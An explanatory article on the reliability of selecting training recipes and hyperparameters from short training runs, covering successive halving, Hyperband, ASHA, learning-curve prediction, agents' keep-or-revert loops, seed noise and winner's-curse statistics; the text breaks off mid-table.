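# How reliable is automated selection of AI training methods from short training runs?

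## What selection from short training runs involves

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the model does some task well. The result depends heavily on choices made before training, such as how fast to adjust the weights, how large to make the model, and which data to use. In automated selection, a program tries many such choices and keeps the one with the best results. A full training run is expensive, so the program usually compares the options using short or small runs and does a full run only for the best one. This assumes that the option ahead after the short run would also be ahead after the full one, which is sometimes wrong.

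A *candidate* is one of the training methods, recipes or settings being compared. The *short run* is the low-compute run used to decide whether to select a candidate, and the *full run* is the longer or larger run for which the selected candidate is intended.

### Runs, scores and curves

During a training run, the model receives examples in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs were, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. Hyperparameters are settings that the model does not learn during the run, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the batch size and the number of layers.

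The loss on the training data is a poor guide to these settings. *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that switching off regularization (techniques that keep a model from memorizing its examples) lowers the training loss but may make the model worse on new data. So developers hold back some data, the validation set, and score each candidate by its loss there, with lower being better. The winner's validation loss tends to make it look better than it is, because the program chose it for that loss. This is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) therefore call for a third set of data to measure the final model.

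Two runs of the same recipe seldom end with the same score. Changing the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, changes the initial weights and the order of examples. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, lists further sources of variation: random data augmentation, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and the order in which parallel hardware does its arithmetic. The resulting spread in scores is called *seed noise*. A run can also end on a good step by chance if the loss still fluctuates late in training.

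A learning curve plots a candidate's score against how long it has trained, usually measured in steps or epochs. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) also covers curves that plot the score against the number of training examples.

Suppose a team has a small language model and three recipes for training it. A is the baseline, the recipe already in use. B has a larger batch size, and C has a lower learning rate. The team trains the model with each recipe for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) and gets validation losses of 3.32 for A, 3.26 for B and 3.36 for C (these numbers are invented). B has the lowest loss so far, so a program that selects by loss keeps B and drops the other two.

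### Why full runs for everyone are out of reach

If a full run takes ten hours, the team can train all three recipes to the end. Fully training a hundred recipes would take a thousand hours, or about six weeks on one machine, while a hundred five-minute runs would take a little over eight hours.

IEEE's *Hyperparameter optimization* puts the training time for one candidate anywhere from minutes to weeks. *Dive into Deep Learning* estimates that trying ten settings of a modest image classifier takes a day, at a bit over two hours per run. Large language models are at the long end of the range. The efficient tuning methods that Franceschi and colleagues survey still need at least a few runs at full budget, which they consider infeasible for contemporary language models. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, pass on a secondhand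 account that developers instead train several small models, enlarge the best ones, and enlarge the best of those again. This process doesn't show how the discarded recipes would have performed at full size.

Several kinds of program do the selecting. Hyperparameter tuners such as Optuna or Google Vizier search within ranges that a person has defined. The simplest method, random search, draws settings at random from those ranges. More elaborate tuners use a statistical model fitted to the results so far to choose the next setting, or drop weak candidates in rounds, as successive halving does.

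In architecture search, the program also designs the network. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) reviews early work in which training every design from scratch took thousands of GPU-days. One well-known search from 2017 used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. Researchers therefore turned to substitutes for a full run that need less computation, such as training for fewer epochs, on a fraction of the data, on lower-resolution images, or with narrower or shallower networks.

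The newest selectors are AI agents that edit the training code, so a candidate can be any change the agent can write. freeCodeCamp describes a typical setup. A person writes a page of rules, and the agent makes one change to the code, trains for five minutes, checks the loss, keeps or reverts the change, and repeats. This is a *keep-or-revert loop*. Each kept change becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a change kept by mistake stays in the code unless a later edit removes it.

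### What a short-run score contains

Garai and Samui (2026), in *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, write the score of a briefly trained network as a sum of its accuracy after full training, a systematic bias, and random noise. The bias can come from stopping early or from testing on something other than the real target. The remedies differ, so it helps to give each source its own term:

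*s = v + e + m + z*

Here *s* is the short-run score, and *v* is the full-run value, which is the candidate's average result on the measure that matters over many full-length runs at full size. It is an average because full runs have seed noise too. The stand-in error, *m*, is the amount by which this average would change if the full-length training used a smaller model or the results were scored with a substitute metric. The term *e* is the further change from stopping that training early. The remainder, *z*, is noise from the seed and from the particular examples in the validation set. Each term starts where the previous one ends, so the sum is exact by construction, but it assumes that *s* and *v* are on the same scale. If the short run is scored by loss and the team cares about, say, success at writing programs, only the order of the candidates can carry over.

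For the three recipes, the hidden parts might look like this:

| Recipe | Full-run value (*v*) | Stopping early (*e*) | Smaller model (*m*) | Noise (*z*) | Five-minute loss (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 2.80 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.02 | 3.32 |
| B (larger batch) | 2.81 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 3.26 |
| C (lower learning rate) | 2.74 | +0.50 | +0.11 | +0.01 | 3.36 |

The selection program can use only the last column. Recipe C performs best in the full run but ranks last after five minutes.

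The systematic errors in the table are much larger than the differences between the recipes, but most of that error is harmless. A and B each have an error of 0.50, which cancels when the program compares them. Garai and Samui prove more generally that a bias common to all candidates cancels in every pairwise comparison. Elsken and colleagues similarly note that low-compute approximations in architecture search typically underestimate performance, which matters little as long as the ranking stays stable.

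Ranking errors come from the part of the bias that differs between candidates. C's bias is 0.61 and A's is 0.50. The difference of 0.11 is larger than C's true lead of 0.06, so the short runs rank A above C. There is reason to expect such differences in practice. Garai and Samui point out that brief training may make small networks look weaker than they are and large ones look stronger, so the error depends on model size, which the search also varies.

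Suppose the team now repeats each five-minute run with new seeds and averages the results. The noise in an average of *n* independent runs shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four runs halve it and sixteen quarter it. With enough repeats, the losses settle near 3.30 for A, 3.31 for B and 3.35 for C. B's apparent advantage over the baseline disappears because it was luck. C stays in last place because every repeat stops at five minutes on the same small model and so includes the same 0.61. Further repeats would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The team has to train for longer to shrink *e*, and use a larger model or a metric closer to the real target to shrink *m*.

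Repeating runs with different seeds does not remove all of the noise. If every run uses the same validation set, the noise from which examples happen to be in it remains, and reducing it requires more validation data. In Garai and Samui's analysis, a larger evaluation set reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged, which is also true of more seeds.

### Three goals that need different reliability

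How much this matters depends on what the short runs are for. Removing bad candidates is the least demanding use. Jamieson and Talwalkar sum up the case for short runs as "Bad configurations look bad early". A recipe whose loss is one point worse than the rest will still look worse after an error of 0.11 in its favour, and some recipes fail outright within minutes.

Finding a good candidate requires more, and it is what most users want. Franceschi and colleagues describe the usual aim as finding "reasonably good" settings quickly, without claiming that they are optimal. Good candidates are also not that rare. If a program draws *n* settings at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the best fraction *q* of all settings is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, a formula that Dive into Deep Learning sets as an exercise. With 59 draws, the chance of including a setting from the best 5 percent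 is at least 95 percent. The program must still identify a good setting among the 59, but when several are nearly equal, it can choose any of them.

Identifying the single best candidate is much harder, since the runner-up may be very close. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Two learning curves are certain to be in the right order once each is within half the final gap of its own final value, and Jamieson and Talwalkar base their analysis on this condition. A and C end 0.06 apart, so each curve would have to be within 0.03 of its final value. After five minutes on the small model, both are at least 0.40 from their final values on that model, and the model's size adds further error. The condition is stricter than necessary, because error shared by both curves cancels when they are compared, but it explains why near-ties can require almost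 the whole run.

A plot in Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization* shows that a few epochs are enough to tell good settings from poor ones by eye, but picking out the best may take all 100.

### Measuring how reliable a selection is

A selector can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* means keeping a candidate that is no better than the baseline. *False rejection* means dropping one that would have been better in a full run. The team with the three recipes makes both errors when it keeps B and drops C. Requiring a larger margin before accepting a change makes false acceptance less likely but false rejection more likely. Google warns about false acceptance in particular, because a change that beats the current recipe once may show no consistent advantage in repeated experiments, yet the complexity it adds stays in the training code.

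False rejections are harder to notice because the dropped candidate never gets a full run to show how it would have done. Candidates that start slowly are obviously at risk. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, observe that rules that promote only the current leaders in effect assume that the learning curves of discarded candidates would not have crossed those of the leaders later.

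An error count gives a near miss the same weight as a much worse choice. *Regret* measures how much worse the selected candidate's full-run value is than the best available candidate's. If the team chooses B, its regret is 2.81 − 2.74 = 0.07. If it chooses A, as it would after many repeats, its regret is 0.06, so averaging over those repeats reduces regret by only 0.01. *Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (2020) scores early-stopping decisions by regret, and in one of its examples of a wrong decision, the two models' final accuracies differ by only 0.0022, which almost nobody would mind.

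Computing regret requires the full-run values of all candidates, which are not available during a live search. Researchers therefore use tabular benchmarks, which store the results of training every candidate in full. A selection method can then look up a candidate's results instead of training it. Franceschi and colleagues describe several such benchmarks.

*Rank agreement* concerns the whole order of the candidates. Take every possible pair and count the pairs that the short runs put in the wrong order. With *D* such inversions among *P* candidates, the rank correlation known as Kendall's tau is

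*τ* = 1 − 2*D* / (*P*(*P* − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when half the pairs are inverted and −1 when all of them are. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + *τ*)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80 percent of pairs are in the right order. The five-minute scores of A, B and C invert all three pairs, so tau is −1. Averaging out the noise puts A and B in the right order and raises tau to −1/3.

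Rank correlation can be high even when short runs fail to identify the best candidate. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs. If the short runs order 19 of them perfectly but put the best one last, only 19 pairs are inverted, and Kendall's tau is still 0.8.

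## Rules for dropping candidates

A tuning program needs a rule for when to stop training a candidate. Some rules compare candidates with one another at fixed points in training, some predict where each learning curve will end, and some compare each new candidate with the current best. Most of these algorithms date from 2013 to 2020, and tuning libraries such as Optuna and Ray Tune still include them. Their inventors measured large speed-ups, but mostly on small models, so those figures are a poor guide to the speed-ups on current models.

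### Successive halving

Successive halving takes four inputs: the number of candidates, the amount of training before the first comparison, the most training any candidate can get, and the factor by which the number of candidates shrinks at each stage. The program trains all the candidates for the first amount, ranks them by validation loss, drops the worst and trains the rest for longer. It repeats this until one candidate is left. Despite the name, many programs keep the best third at each stage instead of the best half. The amount of training can be measured in epochs, training examples or elapsed time.

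Syne Tune's *Asynchronous Successive Halving and Hyperband*, part of the manual of an open-source tuning library, works through a case with 81 candidates and a full run of 81 epochs. The program keeps a third of the candidates at each stage and triples their training:

| Candidates in the stage | Each trains up to | Epochs spent if runs restart | Epochs spent if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 epoch | 81 | 81 |
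| 27 | 3 epochs | 81 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 epochs | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 27 epochs | 81 | 54 |
| 1 | 81 epochs | 81 | 54 |
| **Total** | | **405** | **297** |

The last column applies if the program saves the state of each paused run, so that a candidate going from 9 epochs to 27 needs only 18 more. Training all 81 candidates to the end would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 epochs. Successive halving takes 297, fewer than four full runs would need.

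The saving comes with a risk of dropping the best candidate. Suppose that candidate has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the four cuts. Its chance of surviving all four is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 percent, so the search loses it about one time in three. To have a 90 percent chance overall, it would need a chance of more than 97 percent at every cut. It also has to rank higher at each successive cut. After one epoch, it only has to be in the top 27 of 81, but after 27 epochs it has to be first of the remaining three.

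A run in Dive into Deep Learning shows how arbitrary the first round of dropping candidates can be. The program trained eight settings of a small image classifier for two epochs, and all eight had an error rate of 0.9, no better than guessing among ten classes. It had to keep four, and it kept the first four on its list. One of these reached an error rate of 0.28 after ten epochs. Nobody knows how the four dropped settings would have done. The textbook's formal description of the method also assumes that error falls as training continues, but in another of the book's runs, the last remaining setting's error rate rose from 0.26 after eight epochs to 0.33 after ten.

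### When the best candidate is certain to survive

Jamieson and Talwalkar trace their interest in the method to a colleague, Evan Sparks, who had noticed that early loss was surprisingly predictive of final performance and was discarding half of his candidates at regular intervals. His approach resembled successive halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh had published in 2013 for slot-machine problems with random payoffs. Their analysis did not apply to learning curves, because successive points on a learning curve are not independent draws around a fixed average.

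In 2016, Jamieson and Talwalkar proved a guarantee for learning curves. Let *L<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) be the loss of candidate *i* after *t* units of training, and *f<sub>i</sub>* the value at which this loss eventually settles. Number the candidates from best to worst, so that *f*<sub>1</sub> is the lowest final loss. The *envelope* *g*(*t*) limits how far any candidate can still be from its final loss after *t* units:

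|*L<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) − *f<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ *g*(*t*) for every candidate *i*

It is the tightest such limit that never rises as *t* grows. Let *T*(*x*) be the amount of training it takes for the envelope to shrink to *x*. Successive halving is then certain to return the best of *n* candidates if the total budget *B*, summed over all of them, satisfies

*B* > 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ × max<sub>*i* ≥ 2</sub> [ *i* × (1 + *T*((*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f*<sub>1</sub>)/2)) ]

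The half-brackets mean rounding up. The formula applies to the version that drops half the remaining candidates at each stage and uses the same amount of compute for every stage.

In an example with eight candidates, the first cut drops the best one only if at least four others score better. At least one of those four must rank fifth or lower in the true order, so the cut is safe once training has gone on long enough to separate the best candidate from the fifth and all those below it. With four candidates left, the program has to separate the best from the third, and only the last cut requires separating it from the second. In general, when a cut depends on telling the best candidate from number *i*, at most 2*i* candidates are still in training, which is why the formula contains the factor 2*i*. The logarithm is the number of stages that share the budget.

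Candidates with similar final losses need more training to separate because the envelope has to shrink to half the gap between those losses. If the envelope shrinks as 1/*t*, separating two candidates whose final losses differ by 0.10 takes 20 units of training, and a difference of 0.05 takes 40. If the curves settle more slowly, with the envelope shrinking as 1/√*t*, the same differences take 400 and 1,600 units.

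A user can rarely check the condition, because the final gaps are unknown during the search and the envelope depends on parts of the curves not yet observed. A loss that has been flat for a thousand steps may still drop later. Jamieson and Talwalkar assume only that each loss settles eventually, with no limit on how long this takes. They point out that, without knowing the envelope, no algorithm can prove that a candidate is or is not the best. A user can keep doubling the budget until it is large enough, but the results won't show when it is.

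They also prove a fallback guarantee for budgets that are too small. The final loss of the selected candidate exceeds the best by at most 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ × *g*(⌊*B*/(*n*⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉)⌋). This bound also depends on the unknown envelope *g*.

The proof treats each learning curve as a fixed sequence of numbers, so "best" means best in these particular runs, and a recipe that got a lucky seed counts as good. The guarantee covers *e* in the earlier formula, the error from stopping early, but not seed noise or the error from using a smaller model.

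Prior beliefs can help make up for the missing information. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) ranks the candidates by an estimate that combines their scores with assumptions about how well such settings usually perform. The program can end a stage early, depending on the estimate, so the budget is a maximum rather than a fixed amount. The savings presumably depend on how accurate the assumptions are.

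### Hyperband: several answers to "how early?"

In successive halving, the timing of the first cut needs the most care. Syne Tune's manual warns that after too little training, the scores depend more on the random initial weights than on the data, so the program drops candidates arbitrarily. If the first cut comes too late, even the worst candidates get a lot of training and the method no longer saves compute.

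Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, describe this as a choice between many candidates with little training each and few candidates with more. The right choice depends on the envelope and on how close the final losses are, and the user knows neither. Hyperband avoids the choice by running successive halving several times with different first cuts. Each of these runs is a *bracket*, with its own randomly drawn candidates. For a full run of 81 epochs, the brackets are:

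| First comparison after | Candidates at each stage | Epochs spent if runs resume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 81, 27, 9, 3, 1 | 297 |
| 3 epochs | 27, 9, 3, 1 | 243 |
| 9 epochs | 9, 3, 1 | 189 |
| 27 epochs | 6, 2 | 270 |
| 81 epochs | 5 | 405 |

The last bracket is ordinary random search with no early cuts. Together the five brackets take 1,404 epochs, almost five times as many as the first one alone. In theory, hedging across brackets increases the required budget only by logarithmic factors, but a factor of five matters to someone paying for the GPUs.

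Whether Hyperband is worth using depends on the task. On a small digit-recognition network, the bracket with 27 candidates gave the best average results over 70 trials, and Hyperband came close. On two of three harder image datasets, repeating only the most aggressive bracket beat all the other methods, including Hyperband. Syne Tune's *Synchronous Successive Halving and Hyperband* calls Hyperband's advantages "mostly theoretical". Hyperband can help when successive halving would clearly make its first cut too early, but it tends to do worse than successive halving with a well-chosen first cut.

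Hyperband also gives an individual slow starter little protection. Only 11 of the 128 candidates in the table are in brackets that make no cuts before epoch 27. A candidate that needs 27 epochs to show its quality therefore has about a 9 percent chance of being in one of those brackets, and otherwise it faces an earlier cut.

### ASHA: promotion without waiting

Successive halving cannot make a cut until every candidate in the stage has finished. On a cluster, one slow or crashed run delays the rest. In the last stage of the 81-candidate example, a single candidate trains for 54 epochs while the other machines are idle, unless they start a new round.

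*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduced the asynchronous successive halving algorithm (ASHA), which removes the wait for all candidates to finish a stage. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program checks the stages from last to first for a candidate that is in the top third of the results recorded there so far and has not yet moved up. If it finds one, the machine trains that candidate to the next stage. Otherwise, the machine starts a new candidate at the first stage.

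ASHA's drawback is that it can promote candidates too early. Once three candidates have finished their first epoch, the best of them moves up immediately, even if 50 of the next 78 turn out to be better. Li and colleagues estimate that about √*n* of the first *n* candidates move up by mistake. That would be about 9 of 27 promotions with 81 candidates, and about 100 of more than 3,300 with 10,000, so the share of mistaken promotions shrinks as the search grows. On two image-classification tasks with a single machine, they found no meaningful difference between ASHA and ordinary successive halving.

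Promoting a candidate too early wastes training time but does not in itself eliminate a good one. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, candidates outside the top third stay paused and can still move up if later arrivals do worse. Syne Tune also offers a stopping version, which permanently ends a run if the candidate is outside the top third when it reaches a stage. This version can wrongly reject a good candidate just because it arrived after a few strong ones.

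*Hyper-Tune* (2022) objects that the wasted training can be substantial, because early promotions are based on only a few results. Its variant delays promotions to make mistaken ones rarer, without stopping all training between stages.

ASHA's default settings drop candidates very early. The program keeps a quarter of the candidates at each stage, and in its most aggressive bracket it first compares them after 1/256 of a full run. About 70 percent of all candidates go into that bracket. If a full run takes ten hours, these candidates train for less than two and a half minutes before the first cut.

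### One cutoff for everyone

The simplest rule gives every candidate the same amount of training and picks the one with the lowest loss. Every candidate must therefore train long enough to separate the best from the second-best, which is the hardest comparison. To guarantee finding the best one, the rule needs a budget of about *n* × *T*((*f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>)/2), and Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that a smaller budget can fail in the worst case. Successive halving uses less training because it drops most candidates before it has to make that comparison.

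How much training successive halving saves depends on the number of candidates. Jamieson and Talwalkar work out a case in which the final losses are evenly spaced and the envelope shrinks roughly as 1/*t*. With *n* candidates, the ratio of successive halving's training budget to that of equal training is then 4*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* to *n*<sup>2</sup>. The budgets are equal at 16 candidates, but at 1,000 successive halving needs about 1/25 as much training.

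A fixed cutoff can also serve as a filter before full training. The program might train 81 candidates for one epoch, keep the best three and train these to the end. This takes 81 + 3 × 80 = 321 epochs, close to the 297 of successive halving. The best candidate then faces one early cut instead of four, but it has to be in the top 3 after one epoch instead of the top 27. If early scores are mostly noise, this makes the fixed cutoff the worse choice. If early ranks are fairly stable, the fixed cutoff has the advantage of comparing the three finalists only after full training. Egele and colleagues found that a one-epoch cutoff can rival the more elaborate rules.

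### Predicting the rest of the curve

Ranking candidates by their current loss penalizes slow starters. Learning-curve extrapolation is meant to correct for this by ranking them on their predicted final score. The program fits a statistical model to the curve so far, predicts the rest with a margin of uncertainty, and stops the run if its chance of beating the current best is too small. Recipe C from the earlier example is in last place after five minutes but has the most improvement still to come, so a good prediction could keep it from being dropped.

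It is difficult to make good predictions from a short piece of a learning curve. *Supervising the Multi-Fidelity Race of Hyperparameter Configurations* (Wistuba, Kadra and Grabocka, 2022) reviews earlier attempts, including a 2015 method that combines several standard curve formulas. That method can work from a single run, but it needs a fairly long stretch of the run, so stopping early saves less compute. The *Hyperband* paper objects more generally that assumptions about the shape of learning curves are hard to verify, and that performance can drop sharply when they are wrong.

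Wistuba and colleagues' own method, DyHPO, has no stages. Its statistical model uses each candidate's settings, amount of training so far and learning curve to estimate how much one more epoch would be expected to improve on the best score that any candidate has had at that epoch. The formula counts a shortfall as zero, so a candidate that would probably fall short gets a small estimate rather than a negative one. The program picks the candidate with the highest estimate, trains it for one epoch, updates the model and chooses again. It only pauses candidates, so it can return to one that started weakly. The motivation is that a well-regularized network often learns more slowly in the first few epochs than an unregularized one but ends up better.

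Pausing and resuming runs based on predictions goes back to freeze-thaw, a 2014 method. Newer versions use neural networks trained in advance on artificial learning curves, so they don't need to fit a new statistical model for every search. *ICICLE* (2026) extends this approach to searches in which the number of hyperparameters varies, and its artificial curves cover a wider range of noise and shapes.

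Better predictions do not necessarily justify the resources they require. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues tested whether prediction improves successive halving in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (August 2025). They trained three kinds of neural network to predict clicks on online advertisements, using 24 days of data from the company Criteo, and recorded 512 complete learning curves for each kind. They then simulated a search by drawing 256 of the curves at random and revealing them gradually, repeating this 100 times for each setting.

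Both versions of successive halving made no cuts during the first 10 percent of training and then dropped half of the remaining candidates at a time. The standard version ranked candidates by their recent average score. The predictive version used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unknown values from similar known cases and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. It ranked candidates by the share of the others they were predicted to beat in the end. The model needed complete curves as examples, and the researchers gave it 8, 16, 32 or 64. They also varied how many finalists the search returned, from 1 to 64.

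The predictive version found good candidates, but at every level of compute the standard version could do better by keeping more finalists. With 32 or more finalists, the best candidate was among them in all 100 trials. The main problem for the predictive version was that it needed example curves, and 64 complete curves take a quarter of the compute needed to train all 256 candidates in full, before the search has dropped any.

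This result comes from one dataset, and the comparison counts the compute needed to produce all the predictive version's example curves. A team that already has complete curves from earlier searches on the same architecture would not need to produce them again. Lin and colleagues suggest reusing curves in this way, and expect that choosing the examples more carefully than at random would also help. For a team starting from nothing, the results favour using the compute on more finalists.

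### The keep-or-revert loop

The keep-or-revert loop, which AI agents often follow when they edit training code, judges one candidate at a time instead of comparing several. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests research agents on medical tasks, includes a written version of the loop that adds a few steps. The agent first builds a simple working baseline and measures its validation score. It then logs every change with the numbers and the decision, and restores the previous code exactly after a rejection.

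The loop replaces the current code with a changed version whenever the changed version records a lower loss. The user chooses the length of each run, which is five minutes in Karpathy's *autoresearch* project (2026).

The keep-or-revert loop tests candidates one at a time, so it cannot rank them against one another and instead compares each with a single recorded score. It can reject a hundred changes in a row and leave the code as it was, whereas successive halving always promotes at least one candidate, even if all of them are worse than the recipe already in use.

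Each candidate also builds on the last accepted change, so the order of proposals matters. Starting from recipe A, with a loss of 3.32, the loop tries B's larger batch, gets 3.26 and keeps it. If the agent then tries a lower learning rate, it tests a recipe with both changes instead of recipe C, and that recipe has to beat 3.26. If the lower learning rate had come first, the loop would have compared recipe C itself with A.

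The loop rarely retries a rejected change, even when it would work in combination with another. Suppose a higher learning rate makes training unstable and raises the loss from 3.32 to 3.50. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start, slows training a little and gives 3.33. Together they might give 3.27, because the warm-up prevents the instability. The loop would reject each change when tested alone, and would test the pair only if the agent proposed both at once. A search that draws complete recipes at random could include the pair from the start.

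Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, saw this when their agent ran about a hundred experiments on an image-recognition network over ten weeks under a rule of this kind. They describe the rule as greedy hill-climbing, in which the agent tries one neighbouring design, moves to it if it is better, and otherwise stays put. The rule doesn't allow the agent to develop several designs in parallel, return to an earlier version or combine two ideas that failed separately. The agent kept a log of its failures and did retry some rejected data-augmentation methods, but only after the researchers had moved the project to a new dataset. They attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule and only some of it to the language model. This is their interpretation of a single project, and they did not run the same agent under a different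 rule.

Some versions change how much improvement is required or when the code is updated. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), in which agents improve an algorithm for finding stable molecular structures, counts a change as an improvement only if it lowers the objective by more than 0.0001. This threshold screens out tiny gains, but it guards against noise only if it is large compared with the noise. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system that tests several changes to the same version of the code in parallel and updates that version only after the whole round has finished. The order of experiments within a round then doesn't matter, but fast experiments have to wait for slow ones, as in ordinary successive halving.

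The loop also has no later stages. In the 81-candidate example, the eventual winner has been ahead of its rivals after 1, 3, 9 and 27 epochs, so there are several chances to catch a lead that disappears with more training. A basic keep-or-revert loop makes every comparison after the same short training time. Even after the agent has accepted dozens of changes, no version of the code has trained for longer, unless someone adds a longer confirmation run.

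## Noise and the lucky winner

Selection bias makes the winner's score too good on average, and sometimes the winner is no better than the candidates it beat. How often this happens depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between candidates, and on what the program compares each new score with.

### Where the noise comes from

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe how seed noise misled them for weeks. They were fine-tuning language models (training existing models further) to reason in Greek, and accuracy on their 1,000-question test did not improve. They blamed the training data and built five more datasets, none of which helped. Then they ran the same training recipe three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger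 than any difference between recipes they had been trying to explain.

The seed changed only the initial weights and the order of the examples, and the test questions stayed the same, so the whole gap came from training.

They could not have seen this from the error bar that papers usually print, which measures only how much one trained model's score would change with a different sample of questions. For a test of this size, that error bar is about ±3.4 points. It leaves out how much the score would change if someone trained the model again. If ±3.4 is a 95 percent interval, the standard deviation from the choice of questions is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across the three seeds is 4.4 points. The variances of independent sources of noise add, so the combined standard deviation is √(1.7² + 4.4²) ≈ 4.7 points, which gives an error bar of about ±9 points.

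Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points. But the noise may not be normal, since two runs scored nearly the same and the third scored far lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that training occasionally fails, perhaps one time in three. The model from the low-scoring run left out the requested answer line in 41 percent of its responses, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that reliably detecting their largest difference between recipes, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, more than their budget allowed.

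It isn't clear whether initial weights or data order cause more variation in scores. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, trained a small language model twenty times with different initial weights and twenty times with different data orders. They scored it in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of new text, where lower is better. The standard deviation was 0.0140 with different weights and 0.0185 with different data orders. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the second to the first was 0.83 to 2.10, which includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

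Hardware and serving software add noise even without any training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model the same 200 maths problems twice, with random sampling switched off. Between the two runs, 7.5 percent of the results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of this came from batching, in which a server processes several requests together. In a separate test, 16 of the 200 results changed with 64 requests in progress at once, but only 4 changed with one request at a time.

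The test set is the remaining source of noise. When two candidates answer the same *N* questions, the difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses this to calculate that, if the candidates are about equally good and a fraction *q* of the questions are of this kind, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about √(*q*/*N*). When *q* is 10 percent, the standard deviation is 7.9 percentage points for a test of 16 questions and 2.0 points for a test of 256.

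It is often hard to tell how much of the total noise comes from measurement and how much from the process being measured. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on speeding up programs, re-judged the same finished programs to try to separate the two. The variance between repeated judgings seemed to be about a third of the variance between independent runs of an agent. But with only three runs, the interval for that ratio was 0.07 to 3.30, which is consistent with almost any split.

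### Why the best score is too good

Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and each score is their common true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. A single score is then right on average, but the best of several scores is, on average, better than the true value.

The case of two candidates shows why. If higher scores are better, the winning score equals the average of the two scores plus half the distance between them. The average has no bias, but the distance between two independent draws is 2*σ*/√π on average, or about 1.13*σ*, so the winning score is on average about 0.56*σ* too high.

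For *n* candidates, let Φ(*x*) be the chance that one noise value is below *x* standard deviations. The chance that all of them are below *x* is Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Averaging over the distribution of the largest value gives

*κ<sub>n</sub>* = ∫ *x* · *n* · *φ*(*x*) · Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

where *φ* is the density of the normal distribution. The best score is too good by *κ<sub>n</sub>σ* on average:

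| Equally good candidates | How much better the best one looks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*σ* |
| 4 | 1.03*σ* |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* |
| 100 | 2.51*σ* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*σ* |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Trying 100 instead of 10 adds less than one standard deviation. If a team reports only its best result, readers have no way to correct for the bias. Statisticians have long known about this effect. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006, and analysts of online experiments found the same bias in the measured benefits of the website changes they launched.

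The noise does not have to be fully independent across candidates. Any noise they share, for example from an easy set of test questions, cancels when they are compared, so *σ* includes only the part that differs between them.

### How much of a lead is real

In practice, candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Let *σ*<sub>true</sub> be the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and *σ*<sub>noise</sub> that of the noise. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the scores is the sum of both variances. The share of that variance due to real differences is

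*h* = *σ*<sub>true</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>true</sub>² + *σ*<sub>noise</sub>²)

The covariance between a candidate's score and its true value is *σ*<sub>true</sub>², since noise contributes nothing to it. Dividing this by the variance of the scores gives the slope of the line that best predicts true values from scores, and that slope is *h*. If both distributions are normal, the expected true value of a candidate is

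average + *h* × (score − average)

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the average. When the real differences and the noise have equal variances, *h* is one half, so half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate should disappear in a confirmation run.

Suppose a search compares ten recipes and the noise in their losses has a standard deviation of 0.02. The winner's lead over the average recipe then depends on how much the recipes really differ:

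| Standard deviation of true values | Average apparent lead | Share that is real (*h*) | Average real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.2 | 0.007 |
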